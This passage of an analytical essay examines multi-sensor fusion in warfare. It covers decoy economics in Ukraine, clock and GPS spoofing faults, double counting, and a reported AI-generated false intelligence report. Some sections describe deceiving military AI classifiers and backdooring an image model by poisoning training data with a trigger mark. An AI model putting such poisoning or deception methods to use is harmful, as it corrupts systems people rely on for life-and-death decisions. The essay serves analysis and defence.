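Learned fusion is more accurate, but how much more is uncertain. In the KITTI scores for cars that Huang and colleagues list, the lidar detector inside CLOCs reaches 78.4 percent by itself and 80.7 percent when its candidates are combined with those of a camera detector. FocalsConv, which joins features, reaches 85.2 percent, but it is built on a different lidar detector, so some of its lead may come from that detector rather than from how it combines sensors.

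Report-level fusion can recover part of the advantage if the sensors send their scores instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a weak score is five times as likely at a vehicle as at an empty spot. Three independent weak scores are then 125 times as likely at a vehicle. If the probability of a vehicle was 1 percent beforehand, these scores raise it to 56 percent, enough to justify sending a drone.

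Errors are also easier to trace when each sensor reports separately. With a network that combines raw data, an analyst has to rerun it with one sensor's input blanked or replaced to find out what its answer depended on, much as Cui and colleagues did. For three sensors this takes three more runs, which a computer can do quickly. The runs show which sensor changed the answer but not which sensor was right, and a blank input may itself cause errors if the network wasn't trained on any.

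The same problem arises when an operator wants to disconnect a suspect sensor. In the example vote, the operator can ignore the camera and choose a new rule for the other two sensors. If a report from either one is enough, the vote finds 99 percent of the vehicles but raises false alarms at 2 percent of empty spots. If both must agree, it finds 81 percent with almost no false alarms. A fusion network can work without its camera only if its developers trained it to do so or supplied a separate network for the remaining sensors. With three sensors, supplying separate networks means training, testing and updating up to six extra ones.

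An army can use both a neural network and an explicit rule to combine sensor data. A network on a drone could combine images from the camera and thermal camera, which match closely in time and place, and send its output to a headquarters that combines it with radar and radio reports by an explicit rule. The rule should give the network no more influence than a single sensor, because an opponent may need to fool only one of its two sensors to change its output.

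## What it costs to deceive several kinds of sensor at once

Supporters of fusion expect the price of a convincing decoy to rise with every kind of sensor an army adds, while sceptics expect it to stay low compared with the price of the weapons that decoys attract. For the hider, a decoy pays for itself when

chance that the finder believes it × what the finder then spends on it > cost of the decoy

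### Three decoys and a $50,000 weapon

Suppose the finder fires one $50,000 weapon at each target it believes is real. (All the prices and probabilities in this example are invented.) The hider can buy a $1,000 decoy that only looks like a real target, or a $10,000 decoy that also imitates the target's heat and radar echo.

| Decoy | Finder's sensors | Chance that the finder believes it | Finder's expected spending | Hider's gain |
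|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Camera | 80 percent | $40,000 | $39,000 |
| $1,000 | Three kinds | 10 percent | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| $10,000 | Three kinds | 60 percent | $30,000 | $20,000 |

Adding two kinds of sensor cuts the finder's expected loss on a cheap decoy from $40,000 to $5,000, which is still five times what the decoy costs the hider. If the hider switches to the better decoy, the finder's expected loss rises to $30,000 and the hider keeps about half of its original gain. Fusion therefore makes a convincing decoy ten times as expensive, as its supporters argue, but the sceptics are right that the decoy still costs the hider much less than the finder can expect to lose.

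The hider's best choice of decoy depends on whether good sites or money are scarcer. If the hider has only ten good places to put decoys, it gains more from the $10,000 kind. But if it has only $10,000 to spend, it gains more from ten cheap decoys, which cost the finder $50,000 on average, compared with $30,000 for one expensive decoy. This assumes that the finder judges each decoy independently, though ten poor fakes in a row would probably teach it what to look for.

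The 10 percent also depends on how the finder combines its sensors. Suppose the cheap decoy fools the camera 80 percent of the time and the thermal camera and radar 35 percent of the time each, independently. All three then accept it just under 10 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.35 × 0.35). But at least two accept it 49 percent of the time, so a finder using the two-of-three vote would waste over $24,000 on each decoy. Requiring all three to agree avoids most of this waste, but with the example sensors it also misses 27 of every 100 real vehicles.

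Dividing the cost of the decoy by the price of the weapon gives the chance of belief at which the hider breaks even:

| Cost of the decoy | Against a $400 drone | Against a $50,000 weapon | Against a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.01 percent |
| $1,000 | Never | 2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| $10,000 | Never | 20 percent | 1 percent |
| $100,000 | Never | Never | 10 percent |

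Whether a decoy is worth building can depend more on the price of the weapon it draws than on the number of sensors it must fool. A $10,000 decoy is worth building against a million-dollar missile even if 98 of every 100 fail, but against a $400 drone it loses money even if it works every time.

The test leaves out several things, most of which favour the hider. A real vehicle may survive because the weapon hit the decoy, and the finder uses up time and drones checking even the decoys it rejects. However, the hider has to transport the decoy and find people to look after it. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for an organisation of European army commanders, repeats Hémez's earlier, broader rule that a decoy should cost less than the equipment it imitates and take less time and effort to set up than the enemy needs to detect or destroy it.

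### Prices and results in Ukraine

According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024), volunteers built the first Ukrainian decoys, imitation anti-tank missile launchers, for about $78 to $104 each, later for about $26, and sent up to 200 of them to the front. A soldier in one of their videos claims that the Russians fired $20,000 worth of shells at each. He was boasting, and the figure was not measured, but even $200 worth of shells would have cost more than a decoy.

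Imitations of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, attracted much more expensive weapons. Ukrainska Pravda cites an August 2022 Washington Post report that Russia had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them. Estimates of a Kalibr's price range from $1 million to $6.5 million, so ten would cost between $10 million and $65 million.

A plywood copy can fool a daylight camera, but it gives off the wrong heat. The steel company Metinvest therefore added metal to its decoys, as ABC 17 News' *True to life but without the price tag* reports. Later models emit heat so that they also look real at night (The Odessa Journal), and the newest contain radar sources as well (NZ Herald). Supporters of fusion would predict this, since a second kind of sensor forced the maker to change the product. But the price seems to have stayed low. Kyiv Post puts Metinvest's imitation of an M777 howitzer at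 about $1,000, against some $4 million for the real gun. It is unclear whether the $1,000 includes the heat and radar sources.

Western products cost far more. VOA reports that the Czech company Inflatech charges $10,000 to $100,000 for its inflatable decoys, and Robitaille gives a range of €30,000 to €150,000 for decoys made of conventional materials. Even these decoys imitate some signals better than others. Fiorenza (2023) lists Inflatech's own figures for an inflatable Leopard 2 tank, whose "granularity" is 0.2 metres for appearance, 0.6 metres for heat and 4 metres for electronic signals. If granularity means the smallest detail the decoy reproduces, a radar that can separate objects a metre apart should be able to show that some detail is missing.

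The better the enemy's sensors, the better a decoy has to be. Two American air defence officers who work with Ukraine describe its imitation Patriot batteries in Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video, so a medium-quality decoy is often enough. Real Patriot crews also strictly limit their transmissions, so a silent decoy looks normal and adding a radio receiver does little to expose it.

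Nobody outside the two armies knows how often these decoys work. The officers point out that by May 2025 Russia had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year it claimed as many as five more, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. They take this as a success for the decoys, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest because officials can knowingly exaggerate.

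Decoy makers get some feedback from whether their decoys are attacked. "When they sit for too long we know we need to change the design," a Metinvest manager says in The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023). To judge whether a destroyed decoy was worth building, its users also need to know what the attacker spent. A $1,000 decoy howitzer that draws a cruise missile is well worth its price, but one that draws a $400 drone loses money unless it saved a real gun.

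Estimates of the overall benefit of decoys are hard to check. An anonymous source involved in making them told Ukrainska Pravda that military experts say proper use can cut equipment losses by 30 to 50 percent. Robitaille cites a Chinese military claim that decoys can raise survivability by up to 40 percent. Neither figure comes with data. The anonymous source also warns that careless use does harm, because an enemy who finds too many fakes starts to look more carefully before firing.

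### When the weapon is cheaper than the decoy

Weapons have become much cheaper since the HIMARS decoys of 2022, and this may hurt the hider more than better sensors do. The change is easiest to see in the air, where Russia sends unarmed decoy drones along with its armed Shaheds. Their radar echoes are similar enough that defenders have to treat the decoys as threats. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks says such a decoy costs less than $10,000 and cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that an armed Shahed costs $35,000, so Russia can send at least three decoys for the price of one armed Shahed.

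A Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $10,000 decoy pays off if it draws a $300,000 missile more than once in 30 flights. Ukraine then changed this balance without having to tell decoys from real drones, by developing interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500. Against a Sting, the same decoy loses the attacker money even if the defenders shoot down every one, unless it helps an armed drone get through.

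The War on the Rocks article gives discouraging figures for decoys in the ground war, even though its writer runs a company that develops them and has an interest in their success. He also served in a command post during the fighting at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. According to the article, mass production has cut the price of a small attack drone to about $400, excluding its explosive charge and any special sensor. A decoy meant to waste such drones has to cost a fraction of that, and he knows of no documented use of disposable emitters at that price. The claim that deception stays cheap is therefore unproven against the cheapest weapons.

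He argues that a decoy can be worth more than the weapon it wastes if it opens a route for an attack or holds the enemy's attention at the wrong place. This is reasonable, but it makes the test much harder to apply, because nobody can put a reliable price on an open route. Cheap drones also have a limited range, so a side that finds a radar far behind the front may have to use an expensive missile to hit it. In that case the older calculation still applies.

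Chinese manufacturers may bring the price down further. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, which summarises an investigation by The Daily Telegraph, reports that Russia buys inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers from them. Some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars, and the makers advertise heat and radar signatures for certain models, but it is unclear whether these are the same models. Glavcom's *Росія отримала нові приманки для українських дронів*, a Ukrainian account of the same investigation, notes that the advertised capabilities are the manufacturer's own claims and that nobody has independently confirmed that all the models work in combat.

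The investigation found at least $121.8 million of Russian imports from China in the relevant customs category. That category also covers paddling pools, camping equipment and sports goods, so the figure is almost useless for estimating spending on decoys.

### More channels to fool, and more to confirm the lie

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a New America report based partly on visits to Ukraine, lists ten maxims that go back to CIA research. According to one of them, Jones's Lemma, deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe the lie.

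With the example sensors, a decoy that fools one camera, with no other sensor watching, leaves the finder only 48 percent sure of a vehicle, which is a reason to look again. Fusion makes a successful decoy harder to build, but one that fools all three sensors leaves a finder who multiplies the evidence more than 99.9 percent sure of the wrong answer, with odds of over 7,000 to 1.

Ryan and Singer also provide the best evidence that deception now takes more effort. They write that both armies have learned that "placing decoys alone no longer works". A decoy now also needs a heat source, occasional radio transmissions and track marks leading to and from it. This seems to contradict the American officers' view that medium-quality decoys are enough. The two accounts probably describe different places, since a Patriot battery well behind the front is observed less often and from farther away than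 a tank near the trenches.

Most of the added cost may be labour rather than equipment. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the force that plays the enemy in US Army training in California searches for a headquarters, following Russian and Chinese methods. Radio interception finds a likely position, a drone confirms it, and artillery fires. A false headquarters has to pass both checks. It needs vehicles, radios and tents, much of which can be broken or surplus, and a team to run it from several hundred metres away. The real headquarters has to go quiet at the same time, which restricts its communications.

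The hider can also exploit the finder's procedure. The drone has many places to visit, so it stays only long enough to confirm the target. If the hider shoots the drone down, the finder may conclude that the headquarters is real and fire without confirmation. Dolan expects this to work but reports no trial of the complete plan.

A hider can also reduce the number of sensor channels it must deceive before it begins the deception. Before Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian attack in September 2026, the Third Army Corps struck Russian electronic warfare equipment and drone crews. Its deputy commander says that jamming and radio silence helped disrupt and suppress about 20,000 Russian drones. The corps then used false signals to suggest other movements and retook the village of Nove, according to War on the Rocks. All these claims come from the corps, and the account does not separate the effects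 of the deception from those of the strikes.

Checking a false signal can also expose the side that checks it. That article describes how, one night in January 2025, its author pretended over the radio to be a Ukrainian soldier in a trench near Pokrovsk and called for help. His command post did not know who held the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker there to search the trench, with a third, unarmed person who was apparently a prisoner. The false call cost nothing and revealed who held the position. But it deceived people, and he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a new false signal to work for only a short time before the enemy retrains its models.

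### Chinese plans for deceiving AI

China's armed forces intend to deceive AI models as well as people. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reports that *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, has described fighting an enemy's AI by attacking its data, algorithms and computing power together. The attack on data, which is the closest to using a decoy, includes changing how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and even how its engine vibrates, so that it resembles a different vehicle. The attack on algorithms uses inputs that exploit a model's weak points. The attack on computing power ranges from destroying data centres to flooding the enemy with signals that its computers must process.

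In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, the Blue side used AI-assisted targeting to strike what it took for the Red side's artillery. Red had set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of units and troops, and Blue's guns gave away their positions by firing at the decoys. When the umpires stopped the exercise, Blue had lost more than half its firing units. This account comes from the army that held the exercise, so it is weak evidence for how a real enemy would fare. It also omits how many kinds of sensor Blue used and whether the software or its operators made the mistake.

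Chinese companies already sell some of the equipment. Defense One lists camouflage against several kinds of sensor, devices that imitate signatures, and inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. JX Gauss, which makes the radar vehicles, appears to be the same Gauss that The Daily Telegraph found offering decoys to Russia. Western analysts generally consider Chinese decoys less convincing than others, according to UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*.

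These writings show that Chinese planners treat imitating several signals at once as a normal task, as the theoretical case for deception assumes, but they do not show that doing so is cheap. The Chinese military also worries about being deceived. A Chinese drone regiment added real and false targets to its training in August 2023, and *PLA Daily* has warned commanders against depending too much on their own AI.

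### What is hard to fake for long

A decoy that passes one look may fail when the finder watches it for a week. Real units move, use fuel and ammunition, and respond to events, so the hider has to keep imitating all of this. Watching for longer can expose a decoy without any new kind of sensor.

An obvious way to tell a real missile launcher from a decoy is to watch whether it moves. Suppose real launchers move on 70 percent of nights, each night independently, and decoys never move. The probability that a real launcher stays still for three nights is 0.30³, or 2.7 percent, so three still nights favour a decoy by 37 to 1. But if drones watch the roads and real crews stay put on 90 percent of nights, that probability rises to 73 percent and the ratio falls to only 1.4 to 1. Fear of drones weakens the test because it makes real launchers behave more like decoys.

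Decoys can also move. Inflatech offers self-propelled ones on small tracked platforms, according to Army Recognition's *Czech-made M270 MLRS inflatable decoy from Inflatech tricks Russian strike forces*. One Ukrainian company built a HIMARS replica on a truck with a crew, and a source told Ukrainska Pravda that only an expert could tell it from a real one on the move, by the sound of its gears. That decoy put its crew in the path of Russian missiles, a risk that its purchase price does not reflect.

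Supply traffic is harder to imitate. A gun battery that fires every day needs ammunition, and a headquarters receives food, fuel and visitors. Glavcom reports that Ukrainian drone operators check for track marks beside a suspected decoy, but Russian soldiers sometimes make false ones. False tracks take little effort because the hider makes them only once. A week of believable deliveries takes real trucks and drivers on roads that enemy drones watch, so at some point the hider risks as much as it protects.

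The signals also have to match each other over time. A real engine warms up before a vehicle leaves and cools slowly after it stops, while a simple heater stays at one temperature. Robitaille notes that decoys often fail to produce heat consistent or changeable enough to deceive advanced thermal sensors. Radio traffic should rise when a unit prepares to move and should fit what cameras show. If a supposed headquarters transmits at the same rate through a quiet night and a major attack, an analyst has good reason to doubt it, even if every transmission sounds authentic.

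A strike further tests whether a target is real, because a real target's ammunition may explode, survivors may call for help, and other vehicles may come to recover the wreck. Ukrainian teams stay near their Patriot decoys to move the parts around, and tend to them after a strike so that the Russians think they have hit something valuable. The American officers describe a scene in which Russian bloggers study the video of a successful strike and notice missiles that seem to be wooden and a man calmly driving a tow truck up to the wrecked radar. By then Russia has used its drones, and the real battery has had time to fire or leave. The side looking for targets gains only a confirmed example of a fake, which it can use to train its models.

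Checking for consistency over time thus protects a finder who has time to wait. The hider often needs the decoy to last only an hour, and the finder may have only that hour before a real target would escape. The finder can watch longer when the target is a depot or an airfield, where the hider has to keep up the pretence for months.

A hider can pass all these tests by using real forces. In Operation Bolo, in 1967, American F-4 fighters over North Vietnam posed as the less agile F-105s that the enemy was used to attacking. Posey and Zesinger (2025) recount in *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* that the pilots copied the F-105s' radio chatter and carried the same electronic equipment. They shot down seven enemy fighters and lost none. The movement was real and the signals matched it, but the deception required a force of first-rate fighters, which the ambush needed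 anyway.

In 2024 Ukraine did something similar with troops. It assembled a large force in the Sumy region, ostensibly to defend against a Russian attack, and then sent it across the border into Kursk. Ryan and Singer cite this as an example of using signals that nobody can hide. The Russians could already see the troops, and another radar or thermal camera would not have revealed what they were about to do.

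## Jammed links, shared clocks and false data in the network

Faking heat, radar echoes and radio traffic for every decoy takes a lot of work, so an opponent may find it easier to attack the network that connects the sensors. To combine reports, a network needs working links, clocks and coordinates that agree, and reliable information about where each report came from. If any of these is missing, the picture can be wrong even if every camera and radar works.

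### Clocks and coordinates

Suppose a truck drives along a road at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). A camera and a radar both locate it correctly, but the radar's clock is two seconds slow. The radar therefore labels a measurement taken two seconds after noon as noon, which puts the truck 40 metres ahead of its position in the camera's noon report.

If two sensors each typically err by 10 metres, their reports on the same truck should differ by more than 36 metres only about once in a hundred cases. Software that accepts 99 percent of correct matches therefore rejects a pair of reports that differ by more than this and starts a second track. The map then shows two trucks, each supported by only one sensor. An operator might suspect a broken radar or an enemy dummy, although both sensors measured correctly.

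Different faults displace reports in different ways:

| Fault in one sensor | Effect on its reports |
|---|---|
| Clock two seconds slow | Parked vehicles stay in place; a truck at 20 metres a second shifts by 40 metres |
| Own position wrong by 300 metres | Everything shifts by 300 metres in the same direction |
| Heading wrong by one degree | Objects shift by 17 metres at a range of 1 kilometre and 87 metres at 5 kilometres |
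| Ground height wrong by 20 metres, camera looking down at 30 degrees | Objects shift by 35 metres along the line of sight |

Engineers can use these patterns to find and correct the fault, a process called sensor registration. If two sensors agree on the positions of parked vehicles but differ by 20 metres on a truck moving at 10 metres a second and by 40 metres on one moving at 20 metres a second, a two-second clock error explains all the differences. Fixed landmarks such as crossroads are the safest reference for position and heading, because an enemy can't move them as it could a decoy.

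Sensors and maps can also use different coordinate systems. Many older maps of Ukraine use the Soviet system of 1942, whose coordinates differ from satellite coordinates by more than 100 metres. Software can convert between the two accurately enough, but only if the report states which system it uses.

Many sensors get their position and time from navigation satellites. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its clock. The signals come from some 20,000 kilometres away and are so weak on arrival that a small transmitter nearby can jam them by drowning them out or spoof them by imitating them. A jammed receiver can at least report that it has lost its position, while a spoofed one keeps giving a position and a time that may both be wrong.

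Losing satellite time affects some tasks much sooner than others. A quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million takes 23 days to be two seconds wrong, so cameras and radars can keep matching their detections of trucks for several days. Radio receivers that locate a transmitter by comparing arrival times need much more accurate clocks, because radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second. The quartz clock is wrong by a millionth of a second after just one second, while a small atomic clock that drifts by one part in ten billion takes almost three hours to reach the same error.

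An error in a sensor's own position can do as much damage as a deceived sensor. If spoofing shifts the position of one of the three example sensors by 300 metres, its reports no longer match the others, and the two-of-three vote finds 81 of the 100 vehicles. If two of the sensors share a drone, and therefore a satellite receiver, they shift together and form the majority. The vote then places about 81 vehicles 300 metres from their true positions and only about two correctly.

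A drone can check the position it calculates from satellite signals against its motion sensors or landmarks in its camera image. Encrypted military signals are much harder to forge than civilian ones, but an enemy can record and rebroadcast them a moment later. The receiver accepts such a signal because its content is genuine, but calculates the wrong position because the signal arrives late.

### Double counting

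Networks can also create false confidence by repeating a report. Engineers often express the uncertainty of a position as a variance, the average squared error. A variance of 100 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 10 metres. If two reports with variances P₁ and P₂ are independent, the best combination of them has a variance P given by

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

If two independent position reports each have an error variance of 100 square metres (a typical error of 10 metres), combining them reduces the variance to 50. Combining ten reduces it to 10, a typical error of just over 3 metres. But if the ten reports are copies of one, the position is no more accurate than before, and software that treats them as independent will calculate an error of about 3 metres when the real one is still 10.

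This makes the software's estimate harder to correct. If a better sensor then reports the truck's position with a variance of 25 square metres, its report should get 80 percent of the weight in the combined estimate, but the ten copies reduce that to 29 percent.

Copies arise easily when headquarters share conclusions. Suppose headquarters A and B each have one independent report with a variance of 100. A sends its estimate to B, which combines it with its own and correctly gets 50. B sends the result back, and A combines it with its own report, which the result already contains. If they continue to take turns, the figures develop as follows:

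| Message | Variance the receiver calculates (square metres) | Typical error this implies (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, A to B | 50 | 7.1 |
| 2, B to A | 33 | 5.8 |
| 3, A to B | 20 | 4.5 |
| 4, B to A | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| 10, B to A | 0.7 | 0.8 |

After ten messages, A's estimate of the truck's position appears accurate to within a metre. But neither headquarters has made a new observation since the start, so the correct variance is still 50.

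Double counting can also make software too confident that an object is real. With vehicles as rare as in the example, one detection gives a 48 percent chance of a vehicle. If the same detection reaches a headquarters by two routes and the software treats the copies as independent, the chance appears to be 99 percent, so a single false alarm can look like a confirmed target.

### Covariance intersection and the origin of reports

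In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method called covariance intersection, which combines estimates safely when nobody knows how much evidence they share. For a position along a road, it calculates

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

position = P × [w × position₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × position₂/P₂]

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that makes P smallest. Because the two weights add up to 1, the method never counts two reports as more than one full report. If both variances are 100, the right side of the first formula is 1/100 for every w, so P stays at 100, as it does with ten copies.

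Covariance intersection can still improve the estimate when the sensors measure different things well. Suppose the first sensor has a variance of 100 square metres from east to west and 2,500 from north to south, and the second has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 192 square metres in both directions, a typical error of 14 metres. Ordinary combination would give 96, or just under 10 metres, but only if the two errors are independent.

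Covariance intersection wastes information when reports are independent. Ten independent reports, each with a variance of 100 square metres, justify a combined variance of 10, but the method still gives 100. It also relies on each source to state its accuracy correctly. If a deceived sensor claims a variance of 1 square metre while the others report 100, the software gives it all the weight. The method therefore protects against counting copies of a report as new evidence, but a network still needs separate limits on how much any one source can influence the result.

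Recording where each report came from avoids much of the waste. Every report carries an identifier for the sensor, the recording and the time, and every combined estimate lists the reports it contains. When B returns its estimate, A can see its own report on the list and subtract it:

1/P = 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100 = 1/50

The variance is 50, which is correct. Software can use this exact calculation when it knows the origins, and covariance intersection when it doesn't.

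The lists grow as reports travel, and people tend to drop them when they summarise. The identifier also has to refer to the original recording, because two analysts may write separate reports on the same satellite image. The reports have different authors and perhaps different wording, but any decoy in the image has fooled both.

### When the links are cut

Double counting is easiest to avoid if every sensor sends its reports directly to one central computer. This design, central fusion, also makes the best use of all the evidence while the links work. In local fusion, each node (a sensor post or headquarters in the network) combines its own reports with those of its neighbours. In mixed designs, nodes keep their own tracks and also send them to a centre, which returns a shared picture.

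| Design | What a cut-off node still knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Its own sensor's reports and the last map it received | Losing the centre stops all fusion |
| Local | Its own and its neighbours' tracks, still up to date | Reports circulate and get counted twice |
| Mixed | Its own tracks, and the last shared picture, which ages | Two versions of the picture need merging later |

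With the example sensors, when a camera post is cut off, the share of true symbols on its map falls from 97 percent to 48 percent. Local fusion reduces the drop if the post can still reach a neighbour with a radar. A mixed design seems the most sensible for a war in which links repeatedly fail and recover, although it needs more software and more careful records than the other two designs.

Jamming often slows a link without stopping it. A link slowed to 10 kilobits a second can still send about one 1-kilobyte detection each second, but it would take almost seven minutes to send one second of video at 4 megabits a second. Nodes that can interpret their own recordings therefore remain useful to others for longer than cameras that depend on a distant computer.

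The receiving software must also distinguish a sensor that sends no report from one that reports finding nothing. If it takes a jammed sensor's silence to mean that all its spots are empty, the vote finds only 81 vehicles, as it does with a deceived camera. Nodes can prevent this by regularly reporting which area they have searched, even if they found nothing. But regular transmissions help an enemy locate the node with radio receivers, so a hidden post may stay silent and accept the uncertainty.

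### Old reports

A map that no longer receives updates can still look complete, so software should give old reports less weight. Suppose a report places a moving truck with a typical error of 10 metres, and the truck's speed is uncertain by 5 metres a second. After t seconds the variance has grown to 100 + (5t)². The table compares the old report with a fresh one that has a typical error of 20 metres:

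| Age of the report | Typical error | Weight against the fresh report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 14 metres | 67 percent |
| 10 seconds | 51 metres | 13 percent |
| 1 minute | 300 metres | 0.4 percent |
| 10 minutes | 3 kilometres | Almost none |

After a minute, the more precise sensor's report hardly counts. A report of a parked vehicle ages differently, because the position stays accurate until the vehicle leaves. If 10 percent of the vehicles still parked leave each hour, a six-hour-old symbol has a 53 percent chance of still being right.

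Target data can become outdated when a building's use changes. In late February, American forces at war with Iran struck a site in the city of Minab that they had previously classified as a naval facility but that had become an elementary school. The attack killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Citing the LA Times, the article reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. By this account, the missing connection kept the correction from the people who planned strikes. An extra sensor might have helped, but so would connecting the two databases.

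Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in the strike. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released does not independently establish that the platform relied on outdated data. An outdated database entry can also mislead a human planner, so it is unclear from the reports how much the AI contributed to the error.

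### Merging the pictures afterwards

When a lost link is restored, a report that has just arrived may be older than the information the centre already has. Suppose a cut-off post last saw a truck at noon and sends that report at 12:30, after the centre has located the truck at 12:20. Software that keeps whichever report arrived last would show the truck at its noon position, perhaps 10 kilometres from where it was at 12:20.

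A safer procedure has five steps:

1. The nodes compare clocks and positions, and correct any differences.
2. They exchange original reports with their times and identifiers, starting with the most recent.
3. Each node removes reports it already has.
4. It inserts the rest in order of observation and recalculates the affected tracks.
5. Where only a combined estimate survives, it uses covariance intersection.

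The camera post in the example has 189 reports to send, which takes about two and a half minutes at 10 kilobits a second. Recalculation also requires each node to store old reports so that it can insert a late one in the right place.

The network also needs to keep records of deletions. Suppose the centre learns at 12:10 that a howitzer has been destroyed and removes its symbol. A post that then reconnects still has the howitzer on its map and sends it back, so the howitzer reappears as a live target. Database engineers avoid this by keeping a marker, called a tombstone, for the deleted entry. The tombstone must include the time of the strike, so that a sighting from 12:05 does not restore the symbol but one from 12:40 prompts another look.

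### Commercial and public sources

Armies can fill gaps in their own coverage with commercial satellite images, ship-tracking broadcasts and pictures from social media. These sources are cheap and often show places that no military sensor can reach, but armies cannot control who adds data to them.

Suppose an opponent has a 5 percent chance of controlling any given source, and the chances are independent. With ten sources, the opponent has a 40 percent chance of controlling at least one. With 150, the number Palantir gives for Maven, the chance is over 99.9 percent. However, the chance of controlling half or more of ten sources is less than 0.01 percent, far below the 5 percent for a single source. Adding sources therefore makes the picture safer if several must report a target before it goes on the map, but more exposed if one report is enough.

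Public sources are rarely independent, which weakens the first half of that argument. An opponent can post an old photograph of a tank column with a new date and have nine other accounts repost it. Software that counts posts would treat these as ten separate reports, although they all come from one photograph.

Poisoning means inserting false data into a source that a system relies on. It can affect the live picture, as with the photograph, or the images a model learns from. For example, an opponent could add pictures of trucks with a particular white mark to a public collection and label them as buses. A model trained on the collection may then recognise ordinary trucks correctly but mistake any truck with the mark for a bus. Developers would miss the fault if none of their test images contained the mark.

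An army can poison its own training data if it saves labour by letting the two-of-three vote label new images. Decoys that fool both the camera and the radar then enter the collection as real tanks, and the next version of the camera's model learns to classify plywood decoys as tanks. To detect this, developers need a separate set of test images whose labels people have checked on the ground. If they also record the origin of every training image, they can remove all the images from a corrupted source and retrain the model.

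### The Chinese ship

A mixture of sources can produce a dangerous report without any enemy involvement, as a recent American case shows. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

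Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account of the report's origin. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and distributed it. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

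This account rests entirely on anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four of them for the move to intercept the ship and two for the boarding party, while Ynetnews cites all four for both. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the manifest information, did not respond to CNN. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The senators who asked about Minab also want this incident investigated, but Gulf News notes that their material does not independently establish that it happened either.

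The chatbot was processing documents, so the case gives no evidence about models that process radar or camera data. It does illustrate the danger of losing track of where a report's information came from. One program combined public and secret information into one conclusion, but a reader of the finished report could easily have assumed that separate sources had confirmed each other. The standard format made this worse because decision-makers are used to trusting it. Officials also told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before an operation.

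### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can protect the record of where a report came from. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and receivers check the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes even one character in transit, the check fails. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, about 6 percent of a one-kilobyte detection, so even a slow link can carry it.

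An enemy can still record a signed message and send it again later. Receivers therefore also check the message's time and serial number, which makes authentication depend on the clocks. If receivers reject anything more than 30 seconds old, they will reject all the genuine reports from a sensor whose clock is a minute slow.

A captured drone is a bigger problem, because it may contain a valid key. The enemy can then sign false reports until the owner notices the loss and tells every node to stop accepting that key. A node that is cut off will not receive the warning. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage to one source. Keys that expire after a day or so limit it further, but crews then have to renew them even when the links are poor.

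Even with perfect security, a signature proves only who sent a report and that nobody has altered it, so a signed report can still describe a decoy. If the example sensor signs all 189 reports, 99 are still false alarms.

Signatures still make deception harder. An intruder in an unprotected network can add 300 false tanks to the map with almost no effort. If every report needs a valid signature, the enemy has to steal a key or place decoys in front of a real sensor, and decoys require plywood, heaters and people to set them up. Signed records also help analysts correct the map. When a drone crew discovers that a reported tank is plywood, analysts can trace the recording and the model version behind the report, then find every other symbol on the map that depends on them.

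## What to do when sensors disagree

Analysts can trace a false report only once they suspect it, and often the first sign of trouble is that two sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar report a tank at the edge of a wood, but the thermal camera reports nothing. The thermal camera may have missed a real tank by chance, or it may be broken. The tank may be real but unusual, perhaps because its engine has been off for two days. Or the object may be a plywood dummy with metal plates. One disagreement rarely settles the matter, but each explanation leads to different expectations:

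| Explanation | At other places | On a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Disagreements are as common as usual and involve every sensor | The disagreement usually disappears |
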